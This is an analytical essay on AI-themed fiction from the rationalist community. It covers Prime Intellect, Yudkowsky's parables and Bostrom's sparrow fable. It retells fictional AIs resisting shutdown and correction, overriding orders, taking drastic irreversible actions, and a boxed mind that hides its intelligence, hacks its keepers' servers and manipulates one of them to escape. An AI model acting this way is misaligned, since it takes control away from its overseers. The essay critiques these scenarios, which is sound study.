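# Fiction written inside the rationalist and AI safety communities

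## The rationalist community and its idea of rational fiction

Since the early 2000s, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have written fiction about it, at first largely for one another and later for a wider audience. They have written parables, novellas, fan fiction, web serials that ran for years, and scenarios in which AI systems take power from people. Most of the writers belong to the rationalist community, a network that grew from 2006 around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason better and are concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Some of their work is called rational fiction, which has consistent rules and characters who think their problems through, so that a reader could in principle solve the problems too.

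### Who wrote it, and where

The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, born in 1979, who never attended high school or college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on how to keep highly capable AI systems from doing harm. Between 2006 and 2009, he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgment. *Rat Traps*, an Asterisk magazine essay on rationalist writing, traces the whole style to that blog's comments section. In February 2009, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog. MIRI later collected more than 300 of his essays from the two sites, which members call the Sequences. Several of the stories dramatize these essays.

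The readership overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many of them rank AI risk near the top of their priorities. The rationalist community still puts effort into producing writers. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known bloggers, mentions in *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* that the rationalist institution Lighthaven is running its second Inkhaven, a bootcamp that expels bloggers who don't publish a post every day.

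Publishers released very little of the fiction. Short pieces appeared on LessWrong alongside the essays. Yudkowsky serialised his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on FanFiction.Net, a general archive for stories set in other people's fictional worlds. Fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* had its own archive, FIMFiction. Some later authors moved to glowfic boards, where they write a story together in a forum thread, each posting for particular characters. *On rationalist fiction* (2015) estimated that the Harry Potter novel made up most of the genre by word count, while My Little Pony fan fiction made up most of it by number of titles.

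The preference for fan fiction puzzled outsiders. When somebody asked about it in an effective altruism forum thread, *Recommendations for EA themed sci fi and fantasy*, the replies gave plausible reasons: the first famous example happened to be fan fiction and others copied it, a borrowed world comes with plot holes to explain and rules to exploit, and flaws are easier to see in other people's work. Fan fiction also helps a writer with a point to make, because a reader who knows the original can see exactly which decision the new author has changed.

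### Four ideas that recur in the stories

An *optimizer* is a system that chooses whatever action scores highest on its goal. A satellite navigator is a small example, since it estimates the driving time for many routes and returns the quickest. An optimizer need not be a mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls contrasting natural selection, which is blind, with intelligence, which looks ahead. He says his early mistakes about AI ended when he understood the idea of an optimization process in full generality. The general idea covers both, because each picks a few outcomes from a great many possible ones. It lets a storyteller make a machine powerful and dangerous without giving it human moods.

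*Literal optimization* is the pursuit of a goal exactly as its author specified it, even where that differs from what the author meant. If you ask a navigation app for the shortest route when you want the quickest, it may send you down a farm track with a locked gate because that route is shorter, even though the app is working correctly.

*Complexity of value* is the claim that people care about many different things, so a goal that omits one of them can produce a bad world. Suppose a canteen manager plans the menu by computer and enters only cost, calories and vitamins. The program may well return flour, cabbage and dried beans for every day of the week, because nobody entered taste or variety. A stronger optimizer makes the problem worse, because it will push the omitted things to any extreme that slightly improves the score, whereas a weak one leaves them roughly where they were.

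Writers on AI use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that a system can be intelligent without having good goals. Studying locks makes a burglar better at burglary but does not make him honest. The usual argument for the thesis is that in a system like the navigator, the search and the score are separate parts. If "least time" is replaced with "most time", the same search will find terrible routes with equal skill. This gives good reason to think that a clever system with awful goals is possible, but it is weaker evidence about what engineers will actually build, because training a neural network shapes its abilities and its aims together. Some philosophers also still hold that a mind that understood enough about ethics would come to care about it.

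### The standard of 2009

The theory of rational fiction began on 19 March 2009, when Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationalist Fiction*, asked LessWrong readers to recommend novels that were explicitly about reasoning well.

He ruled out Sherlock Holmes at the start. Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic and builds long chains of deduction that always come out right, and a reader who wants to imitate him has no method to follow. Yudkowsky called him "a mutant superhero". His own model was A. E. van Vogt's science fiction novel *The World of Null-A*, whose hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, has trained in General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's system for keeping words apart from the things they name. From it Yudkowsky drew three requirements:

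- The hero's skill comes from systematic techniques that other people in the story use too.
- The author states at least some of those techniques.
- The reader is inside the hero's head at the moment of use, for instance when Gosseyn notices that two different things share a name. A triumphant explanation afterwards does not count.

He knew of only one other author who met all three requirements, Marc Stiegler in *David's Sling*. If he kept just the last requirement, he could add a few more works, such as Greg Egan's *Distress* and the Salvor Hardin episodes in the first *Foundation* novel. He thought such fiction was rare because an author who wants to show an interesting technique of reasoning has to know one. Van Vogt could draw on Korzybski, and Stiegler could draw on Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler.

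Some commenters defended Holmes. One observed that he usually astonishes a client with a small deduction and explains it, which gives the reader a template, and then solves the case the same way from details already in the text. Another remembered trying to make the deductions alongside Holmes and failing, because Watson had described a client's Chinese coins as odd round jewellery with square holes. A third found it easier to rely on two patterns, that anyone who seems cold to Watson is heartless and that the woman is almost never guilty.

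Readers can use that last trick on stories other than Holmes. They can solve even a fair puzzle by studying the author's habits, without learning anything about evidence, so guessing the ending correctly is poor proof that a story taught them to think.

### The later rules

Nothing in *Rationalist Fiction* requires consistent world rules or a puzzle that the reader can solve. Those came into the theory later, partly through a series of Tumblr posts on how to write intelligent characters, which Yudkowsky had finished by the end of 2014, when katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, pointed LessWrong to it. (According to a comment under the notice, the web serial author Wildbow looked at the guide and replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural.")

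*On rationalist fiction* mixes the guide's rules with the blogger's own extensions, but its core rules are clear. Every character should act like a person with an inner life, pursuing his or her own interest unless there is an abiding reason not to. The writer should introduce tools, powers and world rules to the reader before the plot depends on them, even if the characters don't know about them. Characters should show cleverness through their thoughts rather than through jargon or bow ties. Opponents should have real reasons, so that two intelligent people could disagree about the matter. When a character makes an important decision, the writer should go through the reasoning step by step.

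The blogger liked the rule about self-interest because it forbids authors from sacrificing characters for a plot twist. Authors sacrifice minor characters first, such as the formidable woman fighter whom the villain somehow kidnaps. But the blogger objected to the claim to novelty because Yudkowsky had overlooked Japanese series such as *Spiral* and *Umineko* that already followed the rules. That is a fair point about the genre's history, though a little unfair to the 2009 post, in which Yudkowsky asked people to tell him what he had missed.

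Readers then adapted the theory. Their main forum, r/rational on Reddit, had about 26,000 subscribers at one count. Its moderators once posted a strict definition of rational fiction: nothing happens solely because the plot requires it, factions fight over beliefs and values, characters solve problems with what they know and have, and the world follows its own rules. *Rationalist* fiction was a narrower class that also taught usable techniques and gave the reader a solvable puzzle. The later, looser definition treats rationality as a matter of degree, the extent to which a work explores "thoughtful behaviour of people in honest pursuit of their goals". It treats the solvable mystery only as something that fans of the genre happen to enjoy.

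Forum members once applied the distinction between rational and rationalist fiction to *Death Note*, a Japanese manga about a student who can kill anyone by writing the victim's name in a notebook. He repeatedly kills by heart attack, which reveals to the police that a single strange killer exists, and he takes the bait when a detective insults him on television. Several members decided that the story was rational but its hero was no rationalist, since his blunders come from the pride the author gave him. One member warned that if "rationalist" simply means well done, every dispute about quality becomes a dispute about category. Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, an article in a fan-run wiki, reports a related complaint from critics that all good stories need plausible characters and a consistent world, so the label picks out nothing. This complaint has real force against the looser definition, but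 it fails against the 2009 standard because very few good novels teach a technique of reasoning.

It is also unclear how well stories about AI fit the genre. In 2015 Ray Alez opened rationalfiction.io, an archive for rational fiction, but the site had vanished by 2020. A reader commenting on *rationalfiction.io*, a LessWrong post about the site, asked whether the characters had to be rational or only had to face rational consequences. The reader doubted that *Friendship is Optimal*, a My Little Pony story about an AI, belonged there, because its consequences followed properly but it lacked the genre's other features. In much of the community's AI fiction, any rigor likewise comes from how the author follows a premise through, and the characters may reason no better than anyone else.

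### One scene, written both ways

Yudkowsky's example of a character made stupid for the plot comes from the *Hobbit* films. After crossing half a continent to find a hidden door, the dwarf king Thorin drops the key and walks off when the sun sets and no keyhole appears. Yudkowsky objected that he and his readers would have waited at least an hour, come back the next day, and tried again a year later. Posters quoted his example at length in *Rationalist fiction discussion*, a thread on the Sufficient Velocity forum.

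In a simplified version of such a scene, the last light of a feast day will show the keyhole, according to the company's map. Readers learned in an earlier chapter that the feast falls on the evening when the sun and moon share the sky.

> The sun dropped behind the ridge and the wall stayed blank. "Then it was a lie," said the king. He let the key fall and went off down the path, and his company followed. Only the burglar was still there a few minutes later, when the moon came out from behind a cloud and a keyhole shone in the rock.

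And the same scene under the rules:

> The sun dropped behind the ridge and the wall stayed blank. The king wanted to throw the key off the mountain, but he closed his fist on it. They would lose an hour by waiting if the map was a lie, and a year by leaving if it was true. "Read me the line again," he said, and someone read, "The last light of the feast day." "Why that day?" the king asked. "The sun sets every day." Nobody answered. Then the burglar looked up at the cloud, and at the pale edge of the moon behind it. "Because of what else is in the sky," he said, and they sat down to wait.

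In the film *The Desolation of Smaug*, Thorin walks away from the hidden door because the plot needs Bilbo to find the keyhole alone. In a rational version, Thorin has the same temper, but he stays because he weighs waiting another hour against waiting another year, and the reader can check his reasoning. The clue appears beforehand, so an attentive reader can work out before Bilbo that moonlight will reveal the keyhole.

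Many posters in the thread thought Yudkowsky had misread the film. They argued that Thorin is proud and prone to despair, so his giving up too early is characterisation. One poster worked through the options using only what Thorin knows. The door opens on one day a year, so coming back the next day makes no sense, and the company has nowhere safe to spend the year. Another said that rational fiction tends to confuse the rational choice with the one that turns out to be correct, and that checking can take more time than it saves. For example, 260 hours of testing to discover a teleporter to the office would take longer than a year's 250 one-hour commutes.

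They seem right about the next day and the next year. They are less convincing about the hour, which is very little to give up when a kingdom is at stake. The rules allow for temperament if the author has established it beforehand, and *On rationalist fiction* adds that a clear head depends on food, rest and time, which heroes on a mountainside often lack. But one poster reported that every example he or she had read pushed honour-bound nobles, priests and peasants to the margins in favour of people who think like "modern first world nerds".

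*Rationalist fiction discussion* also quotes the blogger Ozy, who proposed "irrationalfic" as a remedy. In irrationalfic, the author studies exactly how people come to hold false beliefs or act against their own goals, and spends much of the story on the consequences. This requires as much knowledge of reasoning as Yudkowsky's standard does, because an author can't depict a mistake convincingly without knowing how people make it.

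### Teaching, exploring and recruiting

The stories serve three aims that are easy to run together, and a story can do well at one and badly at another.

Many supporters of the genre think it should help readers learn to reason, according to Fanlore, and Yudkowsky has said that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. On this view, a reader who has lived through a character's moment of doubt will recognise the same moment in their own life. This is plausible, but the evidence for it would have to be that readers handle new problems better afterwards, not just that they enjoy the book or remember the name of a bias. The 2015 blogger thought it presumptuous to offer a hero's inner monologue as a model of rational thought, and suspected that the author learns as much from writing it as anyone does from reading it.

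Fiction can also explore an idea, much as a thought experiment does. The author fixes a premise, such as an AI that carries out one stated goal exactly, and works out what follows. A good story of this kind reveals a consequence that nobody had noticed when the goal was only stated. But the author chooses every event, so a vivid ending is not evidence that the ending is likely. A fair way to test the idea is to restate it without the story and see whether each step still follows.

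The remaining aim is to bring new people to the essays, to the community, and perhaps to work on AI safety. Testing whether the fiction does this would mean comparing the number of people who came and stayed with the number who would have come anyway. That comparison is hard to make, because someone who will read a very long novel about careful reasoning is the sort of person who might have found LessWrong without it.

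## The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect (1994–2002)

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* was the first novel the community adopted, though it was written outside the community and before any of its blogs existed. Its author, Roger Williams, was a programmer in New Orleans who, according to his Goodreads biography, creates custom systems for heavy industry. He started a story about a godlike computer at college in 1982 but put it aside because he didn't know how to end it. In 1994 an unusually vivid dream gave him a first chapter, and he wrote the rest in bursts over about a year, with roughly fourteen days of work in total. The manuscript stayed unpublished until 2002, when Williams was writing articles for Kuro5hin, a discussion site popular with programmers. He put the whole novel online there for free, with a tip jar.

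Its subject is a computer whose maker has built Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into it. Asimov set the laws out in a story of 1942 and ranked them:

1. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, except where that conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the first two.

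### From a hospital bed to a new universe

Lawrence, the maker, begins with a portable model, Intellect 39, which argues with a preacher and a reporter at public demonstrations. It tells the reporter that if a murderer were drowning a quarter of a mile out and Lawrence half a mile out, it would save the murderer first because it would be more likely to succeed. Then a chip company, ChipTec, offers Lawrence components that signal to one another faster than light, and he uses them to build Prime Intellect.

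The First Law is soon tested when a gunman opens fire on Lawrence in a television studio. Afterwards Prime Intellect refuses to appear with him in public, even on a direct order, which leaves Lawrence annoyed and rather proud. He later works out that the military staged the attack to see what Prime Intellect would do. ChipTec threatens to close the project because Prime Intellect won't kill, so Prime Intellect looks for another practical use that might save Lawrence's job and itself. It studies the company's data on the faster-than-light effect, finds the physicists' mistake in under a minute, and discovers that it can move matter at will.

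Williams derives nearly everything that follows in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* from the First Law. Lawrence sees the danger and opens the Debugger, the tool he uses to edit the machine's concepts. He adds a rule that altering a human body without permission is a First Law violation of severity two, one grade below causing a death. Prime Intellect accepts this rule and another against reading minds. Lawrence then tries to forbid it to use any technology on a person's surroundings without permission, but it rejects the rule because a hospital less than two kilometres away already creates a First Law conflict.

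Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer, has just received a fatal dose of morphine in the hospital. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing her painkillers for years, so Caroline never had the drug tolerance recorded on her chart. Prime Intellect scans the building out of curiosity and finds a dying woman it might be able to save, so the clause about inaction requires it to try. It squeezes her heart, copies the nerve signals of a healthy heart, and removes the morphine and then the tumours. It still doesn't understand what is wrong with her and can't study the problem while keeping her alive, so it builds itself more processors. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is old, and that everyone else on Earth will also die of old age unless it prevents this.

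Lawrence could have tried to shut Prime Intellect down with the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to do it because he loves what he has made. When two military men come to insist, Prime Intellect no longer needs the building's electricity and has already disarmed the world's nuclear weapons by replacing every radioactive atom on the planet. Later, in what the characters call the Change, it replaces the physical universe with a stored description of the parts that matter to people, which takes far less computing to maintain. Everyone lives on inside the description, which they call Cyberspace, immortal and able to have almost anything they ask for.

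Late in the book Lawrence explains the arithmetic behind all this. For each law, the machine calculates an Action Potential:

Action Potential = harm under the law if it acts ÷ harm under the law if it does not act

Prime Intellect has to act when the fraction falls below one. In the hospital, the numerator is at worst an unauthorised change to a body, and the denominator is a death. Lawrence's patches could never have stopped Prime Intellect from acting when somebody was dying, because he could only add violations that ranked below a death.

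### What the laws leave out

Nearly six hundred years later, Caroline is young, healthy and furious. She has learned that about four hundred other worlds had life at the time of the Change, and that Prime Intellect shut them all down. Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. Prime Intellect reasoned that the aliens might someday learn to do to people what it had done to them, which Lawrence sums up as "a very small risk of a very great harm".

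The laws also prevent anyone from dying. Caroline is the leading Death Jockey, one of a group who arrange painful deaths for sport. Each signs a contract under which Prime Intellect does not intervene until the moment of death, then restores them. When a player changes their mind, the Action Potential for intervening is about 1.06, so the sport is only barely possible.

The laws also give no value to effort or risk. Prime Intellect tries to satisfy any desire a person states, and it has gradually come to define people this way. As far as it can tell, a human is whatever began in a human body and still asks it for things. Caroline notices that the definition is circular: the laws determine what Prime Intellect does for humans, but it identifies humans as those it does things for. The borderline cases are people who had Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never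 did anything else again. AnneMarie is one of them. In revenge for the stolen drugs, Caroline had lured her into a death contract with no time limit and driven her mad.

Caroline confronts Lawrence after crossing an ocean on the artificial planet where he lives. He is tired, and he can read the machine's settings but can't change them. One setting is the Action Potential for undoing the Change, and she sees that arguments can change it.

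| What happens | Action Potential for undoing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before AnneMarie's breakdown | 37 |
| Just after it | about 12 |
| Caroline first sees the number | 4.6 |
| She declares that she has not been human since the Change | 3.8 |
| She says that it is too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| She argues that nobody returns from pleasure stimulation and that more people will try it | 2.8 |
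| She argues that, given endless time, everyone will | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks for his own pleasure centre to be stimulated | 0.999 |

If the value falls below one, Prime Intellect must undo the Change, but it doesn't have the resources to do so. The contradiction crashes its highest copy, the only one that no other copy can restart.

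Caroline's central argument is better than it sounds. If everybody has the same small chance *p* of falling into permanent pleasure each year, the chance of escaping for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is. At one chance in ten thousand, half of humanity would be lost in about 6,900 years. The flaw in the argument is that *p* need not stay the same, because Prime Intellect could lower it. If permanent pleasure amounts to death, the First Law requires Prime Intellect to refuse the next person who asks for it, since obedience is only the Second Law. It had already responded to AnneMarie's case by requiring time limits on death contracts. Caroline wins because the number on the screen is based on comparing undoing the entire Change with doing nothing, and neither she nor Lawrence mentions anything in between.

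### The ending and its two readings

Caroline and Lawrence wake up naked and young on an Earth with no other people and nothing man-made. They walk to the Ozarks, have children and try to restart the human race. Lawrence dies after forty-two years. Caroline lives for another thirty-one, and before she dies she tells her eldest daughter about Prime Intellect and swears her to secrecy.

One can read this as the end of a story about bad rules. Williams's later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, gives that reading some support. He writes that Lawrence did not know about more recent ideas on goal systems, and that the Three Laws fail to separate short-term tasks from "supergoals", the aims that would make up an ethical system. Prime Intellect has no ethics apart from people's immediate wants. On this account, Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from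 fixing it.

In the same commentary, Williams insists that the novel is "really a story about people", and much of it is a complaint about life without need. He had known professional card counters who could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They had mastered blackjack, so playing no longer changed them. He argues that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people who live forever must sometimes shrink or forget as well as grow. *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) goes further, interpreting the book as saying that any life beyond the human one is "hopeless, and cold, and meaningless", unlike Greg Egan's novels, whose characters find reasons to go on living without death.

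The second reading fits the last chapter better. Williams gives his couple hunger, childbirth and old age, whereas if the rules were the only problem, a happy ending would be a machine with better rules. But he also suggests that they may really wake up in Cyberspace in an "unwritten Chapter 9", in which case the empty Earth was Prime Intellect's attempt to give them what they needed rather than what they asked for. *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, his note on the unfinished sequel, starts from that assumption, though he warns that it won't be quite so simple.

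If the empty Earth is real, the ending is much darker than its tone suggests. Caroline set out to accuse Lawrence of murdering hundreds of worlds. By now more people live in Cyberspace than lived on all those worlds together, and she and Lawrence kill them in an afternoon without asking any of them. Lawrence tells her beforehand that everything will most likely lock up for good. She is only guessing that the aliens might get another chance.

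### Its readers

By April 2003, Williams estimated his readership at 5,000 to 10,000, and the tip jar had brought in $750. He also received hundreds of e-mails. Slashdot, then a leading technology news site, posted about the novel on its front page in February 2003, according to Know Your Meme's *The Metamorphosis of the Prime Intellect*. Marc Donner reviewed the novel for a computer security magazine in 2004, and the bookseller Hugendubel quotes him as saying that it "evokes the essential contradictions" in Asimov's laws. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommends the book on his website, and the YouTube channel Atun-Shei Films published an analysis of it in 2022.

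The clearest link to the future rationalists is in Williams's commentary, where he uses "Seed AI", "Friendliness" and "Fun Theory", all terms from Yudkowsky's early writing, and praises recent work on goal systems. So he was reading the theorists, or at least people who had read them. There is much less evidence of what the rationalists took from him. The novel's mechanism suited them well, since it is literal optimization in story form, and *Friendship is Optimal* later used a similar machine with a gentler goal. But the moral suited them badly, because a woman in the novel brings death back and is glad of it, while *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the site as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death".

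The book contains extreme sexual violence. Caroline's deaths for sport include sexual torture, described at length, and the plan to repopulate the Earth from one couple depends on incest. Williams warns readers about the sex and violence on the novel's front page, and people who recommend the book tend to repeat the warning and then defend the book. In a review also titled *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Samuel calls it excellent but "not one for the faint hearted", and the site that published his review adds that it isn't dark for the sake of it. That defence is about half right. Some of the violence is needed to convince the reader that people without limits would turn to pain because it is the last thing that feels serious, but the novel could do this with far less.

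### Bad wording or too much power

Intellect 39 has the same Three Laws as Prime Intellect, but it only ever answers questions. The laws led to a new universe only once a machine had the power to make one. Some of the failures do come from the wording, though. Lawrence could have counted aliens as people. He could also have added an exception for adults who understand what they are refusing, as hospitals do for patients who decline treatment. That exception would have let Caroline die permanently whenever she chose.

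Better definitions would have helped less than one might hope. A machine that had to protect aliens as well as humans, and prevent any harm it could foresee, would have to stop each species from ever threatening another, and would probably put them all in Cyberspace. The First Law sets no minimum below which a risk can be ignored. A lifeguard doesn't need such a minimum, because watching one swimmer means neglecting the others. Prime Intellect can act on one risk while neglecting almost nothing else, so even a minute risk can push the fraction below one.

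The obvious repair is to delete "through inaction". Asimov tried it in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where his robot psychologist points out that such a robot could drop a weight over a man, knowing that it could catch it in time, and then decide not to. Other wordings have their own trouble. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" from the same year, robots with instructions to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding almost every activity. (Fables about wishes that go wrong make much the same point with less machinery.)

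Lawrence's loss of control depends least on the wording of the Three Laws. A machine will usually achieve less of its goal if somebody gives it a different one, so it has a reason to resist the change, and a strong enough machine can. Prime Intellect ranks obedience below protecting human life, which lets it refuse to kill but also lets it refuse Lawrence. He could have put obedience first, but then the military could have had their weapon by getting hold of whoever was entitled to give the orders.

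Some fixed rules might still work when a machine has unlimited power, such as a rule that it must accept correction or a limit on how much it does on anyone's behalf. Such rules are hard to write, and Lawrence starts on one only after his computer has learned to teleport a general.

Caroline's complaint about a life without need is harder to blame on the laws or the power, since Prime Intellect can leave people alone when they ask it to. She tells it that being human requires "something to fight, to resist, to work for", and that none of this is left. Yet she has just spent nine months building a boat and taking it six thousand kilometres across an empty sea, without its help, because she badly wanted to tell Lawrence something.

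## Parables and fables used as arguments (2001–2026)

Williams wrote a whole novel about a machine that takes its instructions literally and ends the world. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom usually wrote stories of a few pages, each meant to argue a point. Parables of this kind match a disputed case, part by part, with one on which readers already have a firm opinion. If the parts correspond, readers should judge both cases the same way.

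Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for an AI that benefits people, used a very small one. On an imaginary planet, people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right, the Sinisters want the left, and both call it a moral question. But both want fewer accidents, so they really disagree about a fact, and counting crashes would settle it. Yudkowsky wanted readers to see some human quarrels about morality in the same way. That only works for quarrels with a shared aim underneath, and he admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting issue that people had argued entirely in those terms. (The same document contains "The Story of a Blob", an interlude in its introduction to goal systems.)

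To rebut a parable, a critic has to find something that produces the verdict in the familiar case and is missing from the disputed one. Any two cases differ in some way, so pointing out a difference is not enough.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. Their only tool is an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely by setting the chance of a reset for each. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails at odds of 99 to 1.

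The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photo of the mother and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and resets almost every future in which somebody presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills the user too.

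A rule against explosions doesn't help, because the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also wants her to be unburned, not terrified, and near the people she knows. The user would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but would rather not, and might hesitate to sacrifice a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That morality has a finite description, but he thinks it is a long one.

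His explanation of why the wish sounds safe is the best part of the argument. People don't consider plans they would find monstrous, so they don't notice that their words allow such plans. He cites some early biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, which the biologists had not thought of because they would not have used that solution themselves.

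The arithmetic of the explosion is shakier. The pump multiplies the ordinary chance of each outcome by its chance of escaping a reset:

chance with the pump ∝ ordinary chance × (1 − chance of a reset)

Suppose that a rescue ordinarily has a chance of 1 in 100, and an explosion that throws the mother clear has a chance of 1 in 10 million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely to escape a reset. Yudkowsky also describes a setting for a machine that pays out money, in which $100 is ten times as likely to escape a reset as $10. On that scale, throwing the mother ten times as far as a fireman would carry her makes the explosion only ten times as likely to escape a reset, so the rescue remains far more likely. Some readers have rightly objected that the building explodes only if the user has set the scale very steeply. The parable is therefore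 about strong optimization, in which the score outweighs how likely an outcome ordinarily is. AI researchers have since described a milder design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better end of the plans that a person might ordinarily try.

Others soon applied the story to AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, an introduction to AI risk from 2012, tells readers to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump rather than a super-butler, and Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) adapted the story into a video about why nobody knows how to make AIs follow complex goals. The analogy is weakest here because the pump contains no information about mothers, while a current language model takes the request in English and can explain why nobody would want the explosion.

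In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that the example isn't about an AI at all. It concerns how much information human values contain, which matters because somebody has to get an AI to want all of that, not merely predict it. The distinction is a good one, since a con man may know exactly what his victim wants. But the defence then depends on whether the training that gives a system this knowledge can also make the system act on it, which the parable doesn't address. If it can, the builders need only direct the system to the values it already knows, and that can take little information.

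In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's story about an AI that turns the solar system into computer hardware to solve a mathematical problem. He observed that the story is shocking only because everyone who hears it knows that this would be wrong. At the time, he thought that an AI that fully understood what they know might need no compromises in its design.

The line about an entire human morality is too strong even for people. A firefighter and a caller may disagree about God, animals and Bach, and the rescue still goes well because they agree about everything that it is likely to affect. Yudkowsky's answer is that a more powerful device will take paths that nobody foresaw, so nobody can tell in advance which values will matter. That is plausible for a request to cure ageing and much less so for a request to fetch someone from a building. (His "Failed Utopia #4-2" tries the experiment with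 a wish-granter that has a far longer list of values.)

### Slow aliens and a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the reader takes the part of the machine. The story is set on an alternative Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. After about six weeks, astronomers have 4,194,304 signals, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. After years of work, two theories remain about what the grid depicts. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its opening 128 bits favour the theory that the grids are flat pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth, physicists are predicting the picture almost exactly.

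Much later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that they live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very bright, and that they should hide their own intelligence. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, break into the aliens' servers, and persuade one alien to mix vials that came in the post, which releases self-assembling machines. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

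Yudkowsky draws a moral about evidence from this. One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so *n* bits can at best pick out one possibility in 2^*n*. If the laws of physics fit into a short computer program, a single frame of video contains far more bits than this limit requires to pick them out. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives shorter ones more weight, though nobody could ever run it in full. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

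Readers have kept returning to Yudkowsky's sentence about the apple, and *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) is entirely about it. As Yudkowsky himself notes, bits of information help only if they bear on the question. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity departs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, whereas a webcam locates an apple to perhaps one part in a thousand, so the frames can't favour one theory over the other. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be under consideration, but a mind that lists every simple law would consider it anyway, and the apple does very little to make it more likely.

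The people in the story also have much more than the grids to work with, including mathematics, laboratories and brains that evolved in a world full of other things to learn from. Later that year, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky stated the claim more modestly and without a story. He wrote that a well-designed mind needs less data than a human but still needs some, and that a few programmers acting as teachers, followed by a great deal of online data, would be enough. That is much easier to accept, and AI companies now train their models on more text than anybody could read in a lifetime.

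The escape also implies that a faster and cleverer mind would get out of its box before its keepers noticed anything. Humanity lives through half a billion years in three of the aliens' days, so it thinks about sixty billion times as fast as they do. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through a few billion cycles, so a crude comparison gives a computer a speed advantage of around ten million times, several thousand times smaller than the one in the story. A smaller gap might still be enough, but the escape is so easy in large part because of the number Yudkowsky chose.

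A more serious gap in *That Alien Message* is the motive for escape. Readers never ask why humanity wants to get out, because they would want to get out too. Yudkowsky had warned against this mistake in 2001, when he argued that selfishness is an evolved trait that people wrongly expect to find in AIs. He could reply that freedom and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with no human feelings would also seek them. That argument has force, but the story doesn't make it and instead makes the wish to escape seem natural by putting people in the box.

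### Owls and stones

Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable about sparrows. Tired from building nests, they imagine having an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. An elder proposes that they search for an owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, thinks they should learn to tame owls first. The elder replies that taming an owl sounds difficult and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. Most of the flock leaves to search, and the few who stay behind find that taming is difficult to work out, especially without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

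The lesson of Bostrom's fable is that people should work out how to control a superintelligence before they make one. It shows that the difficulty of taming an owl is a bad reason to wait until the owl is grown. But the fable is persuasive largely because everyone knows that owls eat small birds, so Bostrom doesn't have to show that this one would. Nobody has that kind of advance knowledge of an AI's aims, and its builders have at least some influence over them through training.

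The elder sparrow's plan is also more reasonable than it looks, because an owlet is weaker than a flock of sparrows for a while, and the flock could use that time to learn which ways of taming owls work. Whether the plan is reckless depends on how quickly the owlet grows and whether a tame owlet stays tame once it is strong enough to choose otherwise. These are the questions AI researchers disagree about in the case of AI, and the fable leaves them open.

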